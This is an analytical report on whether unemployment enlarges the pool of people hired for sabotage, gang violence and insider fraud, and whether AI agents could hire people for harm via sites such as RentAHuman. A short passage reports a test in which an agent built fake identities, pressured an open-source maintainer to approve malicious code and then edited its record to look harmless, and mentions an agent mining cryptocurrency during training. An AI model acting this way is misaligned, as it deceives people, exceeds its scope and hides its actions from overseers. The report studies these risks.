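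ICCT sorts the 172 people into five overlapping types. The largest is the settled diaspora, people from former Soviet states who lived elsewhere in Europe. Most often they were Ukrainian, and many had come as refugees. Most were between their thirties and fifties and in a precarious position, often because they were unemployed or in debt, though others had blue-collar jobs. Some Ukrainians heard from an old acquaintance who had stayed in occupied territory and now worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

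About half of the 172 were what ICCT calls travellers, who went to another country for the job and left straight afterwards. They came mainly from Moldova, Serbia and Bulgaria, and most received only a few hundred euros. In September 2025 Serbian authorities arrested 11 people whom investigators linked to a series of trips around Europe. In Paris, the group had allegedly poured green paint over Jewish sites and left severed pigs' heads outside mosques. More recently, Colombians have taken part in arson and sabotage in central and eastern Europe.

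Another 25 people were 21 or younger, and 11 of them were under 18. Many were vulnerable, including Ukrainian refugees who had arrived without their parents and had no steady income. They often didn't know who the real client was.

Criminals, football hooligans and political extremists make up a fourth type. Of the 172 people, 44 (26%) had a criminal record, for anything from petty offences to murder. About three quarters had no known record. Most displaced workers have no record either, so this is some evidence that buyers will hire people like them even when criminals are also available.

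The last type is the believers, 26 people (15%) with clear pro-Kremlin views. Nearly all of them knew they were working for Russian intelligence, and some had offered their services. Most still took payment, often several thousand euros. Their willingness to carry out more sophisticated attacks probably explains their higher pay, even though one might expect believers to work for less because they feel less guilt.

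The word "disposable" is slightly misleading. Around 90% of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, often in a larger group. *Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 agents, found that handlers quite often reused them. Most were men in their mid-thirties, and they worked in hierarchical networks whose parts were kept separate.

### What the work pays

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports payments ranging from under $10 to over $10,000, with some Moldovans working for as little as $58. The amount depends partly on the task, but people also accept quite different sums for similar work. Vlasenko (2025), in *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*, mentions payments of a few euros for graffiti, whereas VSquare describes a man called Hodonovičs who got €400 for it. He had a job at the time, and in April 2022 he left work early, took a bus to Tallinn,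 and helped a stranger of about 18 paint words he didn't understand on a wall.

Some of the known sums were only promised. Detector Media, also Ukrainian, quotes Kyiv's police chief as saying that nobody who agreed to set fire to cars there was ever paid.

| Task | Sum | Paid or offered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in Tallinn | €400 | Paid | VSquare |
| Filming vandalism against a mosque in Britain | £100 | Offered | ICCT |
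| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 | Offered | ICCT |
| Burning a car in Ukraine | $600 to several thousand dollars | Offered | Detector Media |
| Jobs abroad, for most travellers | A few hundred euros | Paid | ICCT |
| Major attacks by believers | Often several thousand euros | Paid | ICCT |

These prices suggest that some people will already do this work for very little. If a few hundred euros will hire someone when jobs are fairly plentiful, a buyer can't save much on each recruit during mass unemployment. A government that sometimes pays €10,000 is unlikely to abandon a plan over a difference of €200.

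Recruits usually start with something small. ICCT describes tasks and pay that escalate together, from very small sums for simple errands to larger ones for arson or explosives. Detector Media reports the same pattern in Ukraine, where people who have put up leaflets are later asked to burn cars. This fits the finding by Bartling and colleagues that people do more harm when they face the choice repeatedly. The lowest pay a person would accept for arson on the first day may therefore be a poor guide to what they will accept after several easier jobs. By then they have been paid before, so they have reason to trust the buyer, and if they have already broken the law, they may feel they have less to lose.

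### Autumn 2026

The sabotage campaign in Europe linked to Russian intelligence has grown more destructive. Incidents rose by 16% in the year to September 2026, according to a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) summarised in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks doubled from seven to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from four to 11.

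The IISS figures are a better guide to paid sabotage than Dragonfly's, though they include other kinds of incident too. Dragonfly counted 194 incidents in the first eight months of 2026, 62% more than a year earlier. But it includes anything "potentially linked" to Russia, and over a third of the incidents involved stray military drones from the war in Ukraine, not hired saboteurs.

In November, British officials warned companies that supply Ukraine's military to expect sabotage, usually by proxies using simple methods such as arson. After authorities stopped an attack on a drone maker, Estonia announced it would close its border crossings with Russia. Lawless and Burrows (2026), in *British officials warn UK firms aiding Ukraine to brace for Russian sabotage*, report that police detained eight Latvians over that plot, which Estonia and Latvia say Russian military intelligence ordered.

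The IISS divides the people who do this work into intelligence officers, semi-skilled proxies and unskilled recruits. The unskilled recruits are by far the largest group, and some don't know what is in the packages they carry. But a growing number of the semi-skilled proxies use more complex methods, including home-made bombs. Buyers also hire existing gangs. In October, The Insider reported that Turkey had detained 85 gang members linked to an arson attack on a satellite station in Poland, which it said Russia had ordered. If buyers increasingly want explosives skills or an established gang, a larger supply of laid-off office workers will help them less.

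### Did unemployment drive the recruitment?

Many recruits were poor or out of work, but that doesn't show that unemployment made the trade grow. A first check is to look at the official unemployment rates, rounded to whole percentages, in the six countries with the most incidents in ICCT's data.

| Country | Incidents, February 2022 to February 2026 | Unemployment in 2022 | Unemployment in 2024 |
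|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 31 | 3% | 3% |
| France | 20 | 7% | 7% |
| Germany | 15 | 3% | 3% |
| Lithuania | 15 | 6% | 7% |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 4% | 4% |
| Estonia | 11 | 6% | 8% |

Poland had the most incidents and one of the lowest unemployment rates in Europe. Spain had the highest rate in the European Union (EU) in both years, at 13% and 11%, and is not among the six countries. ICCT concludes that a country's support for Ukraine matters most in the choice of targets.

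This is a weak test of who gets recruited, though, since about half of the perpetrators came from somewhere else, and conditions in their home countries are more informative. Unemployment was about 4% in Bulgaria, 3% to 5% in Moldova and around 9% in Serbia. Wages in all three are far below those in western Europe, so a few hundred euros is worth more there. The travellers look more like evidence that low income makes people cheap to hire than evidence about unemployment. That is still relevant to automation, which could lower people's pay without putting them out of work.

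The timing also counts against unemployment as the main cause. Russian attacks quadrupled between 2022 and 2023 and nearly tripled again by 2024, according to CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*. Dragonfly's broader count rose from 59 incidents in 2023 to 177 in 2024. EU unemployment stayed close to 6% throughout. Even a jobs crisis could hardly have enlarged the pool of willing people enough to cause such growth. If people without work are three times as likely to be willing as people with work (r = 3), raising the share without work from 6% to 100% would make the pool only 2.7 times as large.

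Demand did change. Russia invaded Ukraine, lost many of its intelligence officers in Europe, and had a strong motive to disrupt the supply of weapons. Telegram made contact easy, but its launch in 2013 can't explain why the attacks multiplied a decade later. ICCT also found that people were recruited through friends and in prisons. It seems most likely that Russia began paying for attacks and that messaging apps let it recruit from far more people than it could have reached before.

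A few recruiters can account for much of the activity. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs* links one Cuban-born dance teacher to at least a dozen agents in four EU countries in 2024. Indrek Kannik, who directs a defence research centre in Estonia, calls mass recruitment over social media "trash fishing". He told OCCRP, in *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, that it has a very low success rate but costs almost nothing. A buyer who recruits this way can get more recruits by sending more messages, even if unemployment doesn't rise.

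Arson and explosives plots attributed to Russia rose from one in 2023 to 26 in 2024, then fell to six in 2025 up to the time of the report, according to an Associated Press database cited by The Independent. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), the expulsion of Russian officers and other countermeasures probably explain part of the decline, though this is hard to prove. The fall was probably smaller than it looked, because many cases become public only after an investigation ends. ICCT's February 2026 update added 20 incidents from 2024 and eight from early 2025 that its first report had missed. Still, changes in what Russia was ordering, or in policing, explain swings this large much more easily than changes in the job market do.

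None of these comparisons tells us whether losing a job makes a particular person readier to accept. For that, researchers would need to compare recruits with similar people who were not recruited. If s is the share of recruits without work and u is the share of similar people without work, then

r = s(1 − u) / (u(1 − s)).

If 30% of recruits were jobless, compared with only 10% of similar people, r would be about 3.9. But many recruits are refugees, who often struggle to find work. If 30% of similar refugees were also jobless, r would be 1, meaning unemployment made no difference. ICCT says that recruits from the diaspora were often unemployed but doesn't give a share, so r can't be calculated yet. Even with that share, the estimate could be too high, because recruiters who target jobless people will hire more of them whether or not they are more willing.

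### Arrests and failures

Researchers can describe only the people the authorities have identified. Dragonfly counted 89 arrests for 100 incidents in the Baltic states between January 2022 and August 2026, but 69 for 210 incidents in Germany, France and the United Kingdom combined. Finland and Bulgaria had 24 incidents each and no arrests. The rates differ partly because of the kinds of incident, since drone flights, cyberattacks and damage by ships have not led to arrests, and partly because some countries pursue suspects harder than others. According to ICCT, Germany recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025 and rarely identified who was responsible.

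The people who were not caught may differ from those in the data. Travellers are harder to catch, so their true share is probably higher than half. Groups may be easier to catch, because one arrest can lead to others. Counting people instead of attacks also makes groups look more common. If five people acting alone and five groups of three each carried out one attack, groups would account for half of the attacks but 75% of the people.

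The failure rate is uncertain for similar reasons. In their first report, covering January 2022 to July 2025, ICCT and GLOBSEC counted 110 incidents, of which 89 went ahead and 21 (19%) were foiled. But as Vlasenko notes, intelligence services don't always disclose the plots they stop, so the real number of foiled plots is probably much higher. An attempt that goes ahead may also achieve little. In September 2024 two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn equipment meant for Ukraine's army and failed to set it alight. In November 2025 saboteurs blew up a stretch of railway in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the damaged track.

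The IISS judges that the campaign as a whole has not achieved what Russia wanted. European governments have not significantly reduced their military aid to Ukraine, and their defence spending rose by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025. But a buyer who loses nothing when a recruit goes to prison can tolerate many failures. If an attempt costs €500 and one in five works, each success costs €2,500, which is very little for a government. The same failure rate would be a bigger problem for a buyer who needs five separate errands to go right, because all five would succeed only about once in 3,000 tries.

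### Young people hired for gang violence

Criminals buy violence in much the same way as Russia does. In April 2025 Europol and several European countries set up a taskforce called Grimm to tackle what they call "violence as a service", in which criminals pay others, often young and inexperienced, to carry out assaults and murders. Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* reports 193 arrests in the first six months, and Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026) reports a total of 280 by the end of the first year. According to Euronews (2026), the taskforce had linked more than 1,400 people to the trade, across 11 countries.

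These totals show that the market is large enough to occupy police in many countries. They don't measure its growth, because a new taskforce will make arrests even if the amount of violence stays the same. They also don't separate the buyers and recruiters among the 1,400 from the people who committed the violence.

Many recruits are teenagers, which is a problem for the argument that unemployment drives people to this work. A 15-year-old who agrees to attack a stranger hasn't lost a job to automation and usually isn't looking for one. Job losses could still matter through the family, since young relatives of laid-off workers in Brazil and Medellín also got into more trouble with the law. A parent's layoff might make an offer of money harder to refuse, but it might matter less than friends, excitement or a failure to understand the risk. Arrest totals can't separate these explanations. Buyers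 who can already find teenagers willing to shoot someone have no obvious need for jobless adults, who might ask for more money and give more thought to the risk of prison.

### Employees who sell access

Some criminals want to recruit people who have jobs, because an employee may be able to look up a customer's details, reset an account or redirect a delivery much more easily than an outsider could. Intel 471, a cybersecurity company, analysed 85 records of the trade in insider help from criminal forums, messaging platforms and other marketplaces. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 45 were attempts to recruit, 15 came from people claiming to have useful access or abilities, and 12 advertised services that relied on an employee's help.

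Transport companies came up most often, in 19 records, followed by technology companies in 17 and telecoms companies in 15. The criminals wanted transport staff who could find or reroute shipments, and telecoms staff who could help them take over customers' phone numbers. They offered fees for single jobs, a share of the proceeds or regular payments.

These are adverts and claims, and Intel 471 sells protection against such threats. Some of the self-described employees were probably lying, and a criminal who advertises for an insider may never find one. The sample also can't show how common the practice is in any industry. It does show that some criminals are willing to pay for help from people who have jobs.

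A layoff takes away the access that makes an employee useful to criminals. Once the company closes a clerk's account, the clerk can no longer redirect a shipment, however badly they need money. Automation could therefore shrink this part of the market, since a firm that goes from 100 clerks to 30 has 70 fewer people to bribe. The remaining 30 might be easier to tempt, though, if they expect to be laid off next, because getting caught would lose them less in future wages. The risk may be greatest just before a layoff, when workers still have access but no longer expect to keep their jobs.

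## Can AI systems hire people to do harmful tasks?

The people who buy sabotage in Europe hire strangers by sending them messages and money, and software can send both. To hire someone, an AI agent needs a way to post a task, pay for it, and check the result.

Krook points out that ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork already handle job postings and payment. Once a user gives an AI agent a login and card details, the agent can fill in the forms, message workers and send the money. Checking that the work was done is harder, because the agent can't go and look. It has to rely on a photo, a receipt or a written report from the worker, who may have faked it.

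*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which examines what AI agents can do, found no general protocol that agents can use to recruit people, pay them and verify their work. It describes agents turning to people mainly for missing information, login details or approval, not to hand over whole jobs.

### RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a website built for AI agents to hire people. Patricia Tani and Alex Liteplo, a software engineer, launched it on 1 February 2026 after building it in a day and a half with AI-written code, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026). Once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search workers' profiles by location and hourly rate, message someone directly, or post a task for people to apply to. The site holds the payment in escrow, so neither side can spend it until the job is done. The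 worker uploads proof, such as a time-stamped photo, and the agent checks it and releases the money.

Sign-ups grew fast and then levelled off. The site had about 539,000 registered workers within three weeks and 590,000 by March. By July it reported more than 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. In early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* reported over 787,000 profiles.

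Far fewer people have done any work through it. In March there were about 50 workers for every open task, and Tani said that workers had completed some 5,500 jobs, but that number is disputed. According to *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools, the German newspaper Die Zeit reported that a researcher downloaded the site's unprotected data in February and found no completed bookings. The researcher reportedly also found that over 400,000 of the site's 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Workers may have completed jobs after February, or the bookings column may not have counted every kind of job. Either way, the number of profiles is a poor measure of hiring.

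It is also unclear how much of the hiring is done by AI agents rather than people. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered his services for $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. When he applied for jobs, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Rogers came to think that company founders were closely steering the supposedly independent bots to promote their businesses. Futurism found many listings that looked like marketing or like people hiring other people, including a request for someone to pick up supplements and do the laundry.

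YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found that 72 of 779 tasks advertised on 31 May carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester. Those 72 came from only 20 display names. The count is rough because users or the sites supply the labels, which don't prove that an AI was in charge. Two rival sites had one listing in total. About half of the 779 tasks required some action in the physical world, 37% asked for a photo as proof, and 31% asked workers to show who they were.

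Proof of completion and payment both create risks for a criminal buyer. Police can use a photo of a finished job as evidence. Becher mentions cryptocurrency as one way to pay workers, but an Iranian lawyer writing in JURIST found that payouts went through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which leave records. The site also showed him no jobs because of his country, so some of the people who most need the money can't use it.

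### Abuse in the first listings

The most detailed evidence on harmful hiring through the site comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar. They downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, all posted in roughly the previous 15 days. Two people then separately judged whether each listing was a security concern. Their judgements agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

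Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7%) came through software channels and the rest through the website. This doesn't prove that an AI acted alone, since a person can write a program that posts jobs or approve each listing an agent drafts. But some listings show signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Other listings told workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake a program is more likely to make than a person. The share posted by software could also be higher than a third, because a bot that operates a web browser looks like a human visitor. Workers can't tell the difference, because the site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 listings.

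Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abuse into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photograph a place or confirm a fact by phone |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open email or financial accounts for someone else |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account or comment on it |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a financial service through a referral link |
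| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Pose as someone else in job interviews and at work |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |

The six classes of abusive listings add up to 35 listings, or 12% of the total. Elsewhere the study counts 51 abusive listings and doesn't explain the difference. The median price of $25 per worker covers all the listings, including harmless ones. In four of the six classes, the typical price was $13 or less.

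Most of this is fraud or misuse of accounts, and none of the examples involves violence or damage to property. The largest class is the least clearly abusive. In seven of its 12 listings, the task was to phone a public library to confirm its opening hours. Another was to photograph a glacier, and another was to meet a man in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar include these because an attacker could use the same method to check facts about a target. A more worrying task was to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them.

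People were hiring strangers for online abuse long before AI agents existed. Mehta and Deshkumar cite studies from 2011 and 2012 in which about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved such abuse, a larger share than on RentAHuman.

They also tested whether simple screening could catch the abuse, using seven rules to detect signs such as requests to create accounts, attempts to move the conversation off the site, and large numbers of low-paid places. Together the rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), of which 51 were abusive and one was harmless. The site seemed to have no such screening at the time.

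The rules would probably do worse in practice. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after studying the same listings, and reclassified two borderline cases as abusive after the rules flagged them. Posters who know a site screens for certain words can also use different ones. More importantly, rules applied to one listing at a time can't detect a harmful plan made of ordinary errands. The JURIST article describes how an agent could track a person's daily routine by asking several workers for one small observation each, and no single listing would look suspicious.

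### More applicants than jobs

The 303 listings drew 50,953 applications according to the study's main text, but its breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. Both totals are far higher than the 12,049 places on offer, of which requesters had filled under 3%. The typical listing had 29 applications.

Suspicious jobs also attracted many applications. The request for help with passcodes drew 79, and one of the listings for new email accounts drew 87. Some applicants may have misunderstood the job, and some applications may have been duplicates or come from bots. Applying also takes little effort and carries less risk than doing the work.

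Still, these numbers weaken the claim that a buyer needs mass unemployment. Suppose all 79 applicants for the passcode job were real and willing. If r is 3 and the share of adults without work rises from 5% to 20%, the buyer would get about 100 applicants for a job that needs one person. Pay also has little room to fall, since a reporter couldn't find work at $5 an hour.

People's need for money may still matter. The site's workers come from more than 100 countries, and many may have signed up because they were already poor or out of work. According to Artificial Studio, the researcher who downloaded the data contacted hundreds of users. Some were desperate for a job and had paid $10 a month for a verified profile, but none of them had received a job. Nobody has compared the applicants with similar people who didn't apply, so we can't estimate r from the applications.

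Workers may also be scarce for the jobs that matter most to a saboteur, those that must be done in a particular place. About 92% of the listings allowed remote work, so requesters could choose workers from anywhere in the world. Only 14 listings required someone to be in a particular place. If the site's 787,000 profiles were spread evenly across the world's roughly six billion adults, a city of a million adults would have about 130, some of them duplicates. If 1.1% of those people would do a certain harmful job, the buyer would have one or two candidates. Mass unemployment could help this buyer, mostly by leading many more people to sign up for odd jobs, even if losing a job made nobody more willing to do harm.

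### Cases and tests

There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent independently paying a person to do serious harm. The nearest examples are the fraudulent RentAHuman listings posted through software channels, including all five referral schemes. Nobody outside the site knows whether a person was behind these listings or whether any worker was paid.

However, an agent has tried to get a person to do something harmful without offering payment. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents worked on a cybersecurity challenge. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, researched the people who maintain a real open-source program, then created fake identities and pressed one of them to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected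 the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the test can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute counted 19 actions that went beyond the test's intended scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task without doing so. The Mythos 5 agent had already chosen a real target and applied pressure, both arguably harder than making a payment.

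No one seems to have published a test of whether current models refuse to hire people for harmful work. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) comes fairly close by having an agent recommend pay. In one case, a fictional company wants to recruit 20 content reviewers within ten days. The draft plan pays them 2,180 yuan a month at first, in a city where the legal minimum is 2,320, and the agent is asked only whether the plan is efficient and competitive. A safe agent would point out that the pay is illegal. But the work is lawful, so the case can't show what an agent would do if the job involved hurting someone.

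Other tests measure whether chatbots give harmful advice. Krook cites one in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses, including advice on where to attack and which weapons to use. A chatbot that helps with such a request might also post a job ad for the same purpose, but developers may well put stricter limits on spending a user's money than on answering questions.

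A direct test would give models a simulated hiring site and record how often they post harmful jobs. It should include users who openly ask for harm and users with a lawful goal that could be achieved fastest by hiring someone to do something illegal. It should also check what models do with partial information. An agent that plans a whole operation has enough information about each errand to refuse, but one that only posts a single errand for another agent may have as little information about its purpose as the unwitting worker it hires.

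### Who would be responsible?

English law can convict someone who plans a crime and leaves others to carry it out, but only if the planner intentionally helped or encouraged the crime. An AI agent can't meet this test because the law treats it as property, with no mind that could be guilty. Krook uses three main scenarios to show how a crime could then have no guilty party.

In the first scenario, an agent breaks the law while pursuing a lawful goal, as in Krook's pyramid scheme example. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the hired workers may not know about it. Krook gives real examples of agents doing things nobody asked for, such as one at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training, but none of these agents hired anyone. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 commercial models each ran a simulated vending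 machine for a year. Eugene Soltes said the agents were short-sighted and biased in the same ways as people. That is a reason not to trust an agent with a vague instruction to make money, but it doesn't show that the agent would organise a crime.

In the second scenario, nobody can identify the user. Without the user's instructions, a court can't tell whether the user ordered the crime or the agent went beyond its orders. The worker may be the only person the police can find, and Krook thinks this would give them a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible.

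In the third scenario, several agents pass instructions to one another and hire people who each know only part of the plan. The user may be so far removed from the final act that prosecutors can't prove intent. The agents may also come from different companies, which makes it hard to tell which company's product was at fault.

A case in which someone deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime is much easier to deal with, because that person is guilty and the record of what they typed can serve as evidence. It is also the case closest to the existing trade in sabotage, where the buyers intend the harm. The main difficulty there is catching the buyers, which changing AI liability rules wouldn't solve.

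Krook also analyses this case and one with a group of users, bringing the total to five scenarios. Each has four parties: the user, the agent, the developer and the worker. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. This count makes the gap look wider than it is, because five of the nine are for the agent, and a crime goes unpunished only if everyone involved escapes liability.

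He rejects the idea of punishing the AI, since a user could simply start a new copy. He also doubts that people could approve every step an agent takes, because it may make hundreds of decisions. Instead, he proposes new duties for the people around it:

- **Users** would face strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for dangers that are common knowledge. Krook compares this to a British law on people who keep dangerous animals. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards to cause harm could become a crime, though he accepts that such a law might also catch researchers.
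- **Developers** would be strictly liable for harm to society at large, as chemical manufacturers are for some kinds of pollution. Courts could also judge a company's intentions by its systems and policies, an approach Krook takes from Australian law. One objection is that developers still don't know how to make safeguards that nobody can bypass.
- **Workers** would have to take reasonable care when an AI agent hires them. Someone whom an agent asks to accept a large transfer of money, for example, would have to look into it first. Krook would also extend strict liability to workers where the danger is common knowledge.

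The proposal for workers matters most to the argument about unemployment, because it would raise unwitting workers' reservation prices. In Becker's model, those prices include the expected cost of punishment, which is now close to zero for these workers. A 2% chance of a $1,000 fine would add $20 to the price of an errand, which is a lot when the typical RentAHuman job pays $25. But if workers couldn't tell harmful errands from honest ones, it would add the same amount to both, and the people who most needed the money would be the most likely to take the risk anyway.

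## How does this route compare with other routes to misuse?

The table compares hiring people with four other ways to do serious harm with AI's help. Its entries on harm and detection are judgements, because most of the worst outcomes have never happened.

| Route | Binding constraint | Worst plausible harm | Chance of detection | Evidence so far | Effect of higher unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
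| Hiring people who need money | Trust and safe contact; sometimes workers in the right place | Deaths from arson or bombs; damage to railways or power supplies | High for the worker, low for a buyer abroad | Many cases with human buyers; no known case of serious harm with an AI buyer | Moderate for cheap local errands, otherwise small |
| AI giving a lone attacker expert knowledge | Skill and patience | Millions of deaths from a biological attack | Low beforehand, since nobody else has to know | Mixed results from trials; no known biological attack | Very small |
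| Cyberattacks run largely by AI | Weaknesses that defenders have left open | Long failures of essential services | High for the attack at present, lower for the attacker | A marked rise since September 2026 | Small |
| Misuse by people in trusted positions | A motive in someone who has access | Release of a dangerous pathogen | Few suspects, but investigations can take years | A few grave cases; many attempts to recruit employees | Unclear |
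| Machines replacing people who might refuse | Reliable machines under the control of a few people | A lasting dictatorship | Hard to hide, but also hard to stop | No complete case | Small, though the same technology could cause both |

### Motive and ability

Large-scale destruction takes motive and ability, and few people have both. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), suggests that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei worries that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive.

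Paying someone is an older way to combine the intent to do harm with the skills needed to do it, and the person hired may not wish anyone harm. Former Soviet weapons scientists caused alarm for this reason. AI can supply some of the same skills more cheaply and without creating a witness, so for some tasks it is an alternative to hiring someone.

A made-up example shows how differently AI and unemployment could affect the danger. In a country of 100 million adults, suppose one in a million wants to kill as many people as possible and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If motive and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. An AI system that gave the skill to one adult in ten would raise that number to 10, a thousandfold increase. Raising the share of adults without work from 5% to 20% would multiply the original 0.01 by only 1.27, even if people without work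 were three times as likely to have the motive as people with work.

### Expert knowledge for a lone attacker

Whether AI can supply the skill is still disputed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other half had only the internet.

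Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with AI tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. According to Amodei, Anthropic's own measurements from the same period suggested that AI might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and the trial doesn't rule out a doubling.

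AI helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

Some participants failed because their plans were wrong, so these results may not show that the main obstacle is hands-on skill that AI can't teach through a screen. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that in one task, about half of the people with AI who got as far as asking for materials then used the wrong materials or method, often after bad advice. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded. The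 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on lab inexperience to prevent attacks.

Materials may not be much of a barrier either. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

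Unemployment matters little here. If skill is the constraint, hiring ordinary jobless people doesn't remove it. At the trial's success rate of 5.2%, a buyer would need 13 novices for an even chance that at least one succeeded, and each would have weeks to question the purpose of the work. A laid-off biologist would be far more useful. But an AI system good enough to put many biologists out of work would probably know much of what they know, and the buyer could ask it instead if its safeguards failed.

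Amodei thinks the best objection to worrying about lone attackers is that few of them may want to use biology, because an attack could infect the attacker and would take months of careful work, which demands more patience than most disturbed people have. He replies that ideological terrorists can be very patient, and that a motive to kill as many people as possible has to arise only once. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's security service, warned that extremists might use AI to develop biological weapons, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*.

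### Cyberattacks and criminal jobs

Cyberattacks provide the best evidence of AI doing work that criminals used to do themselves or pay others to do. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

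The NCSC said the weaknesses were not new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents are also "noisy" and so easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter. Three weeks before that statement, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of software flaws that AI was helping to uncover (Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026)). The rise is therefore recent, and a few months of incident reports are not enough to tell how far it will go. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)).

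Amodei ranks cyberattacks below biological attacks because they are much less likely to kill people, especially on the same scale, and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

Some cybercriminals fear that AI will take their jobs. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes posts on criminal forums by people who expect AI to reduce demand for manual services, especially writing malware and scripts. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports one poster's complaint that malware would get worse as developers handed their coding to AI. Other posters doubted that AI would change much.

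These fears don't show that anyone has lost criminal work. The most vocal users dominate such discussions, and some criminals may be trying out AI without posting about it. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), who studied more than 160 conversations on cybercrime forums, also found growing curiosity about AI. Still, a malware writer's worry is understandable, because AI that can replace lawful programmers can also replace criminal ones.

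AI also creates some criminal jobs, just as it creates new tasks in lawful firms. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with people who can use AI for crime, such as prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models. A laid-off programmer might qualify for one of these jobs, but most displaced workers would not.

Software may also replace people in less skilled work. Sophos found adverts for voice bots that make fraudulent phone calls, a job that otherwise needs an unscrupulous person who is good on the phone. Carlini points out that most people aren't ruthless enough to cheat the elderly out of their savings, and that researching a single victim can take a person hours or days. Using a language model removes the need to find someone willing and takes much less time. For this kind of fraud, a larger pool of willing people is of little use to a buyer who can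 use software.

### People in trusted positions

Someone who already has access to a laboratory, a control room or a customer database doesn't need AI to explain how it works, but usually has no motive to misuse it. Amodei's example is Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people. Few people had access to the material, yet the FBI took nearly seven years to conclude that Ivins was responsible.

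He doesn't appear to have done it for pay, but criminals already offer employees money for their access. A layoff ends that access, but the fear of being laid off could make selling it more tempting.

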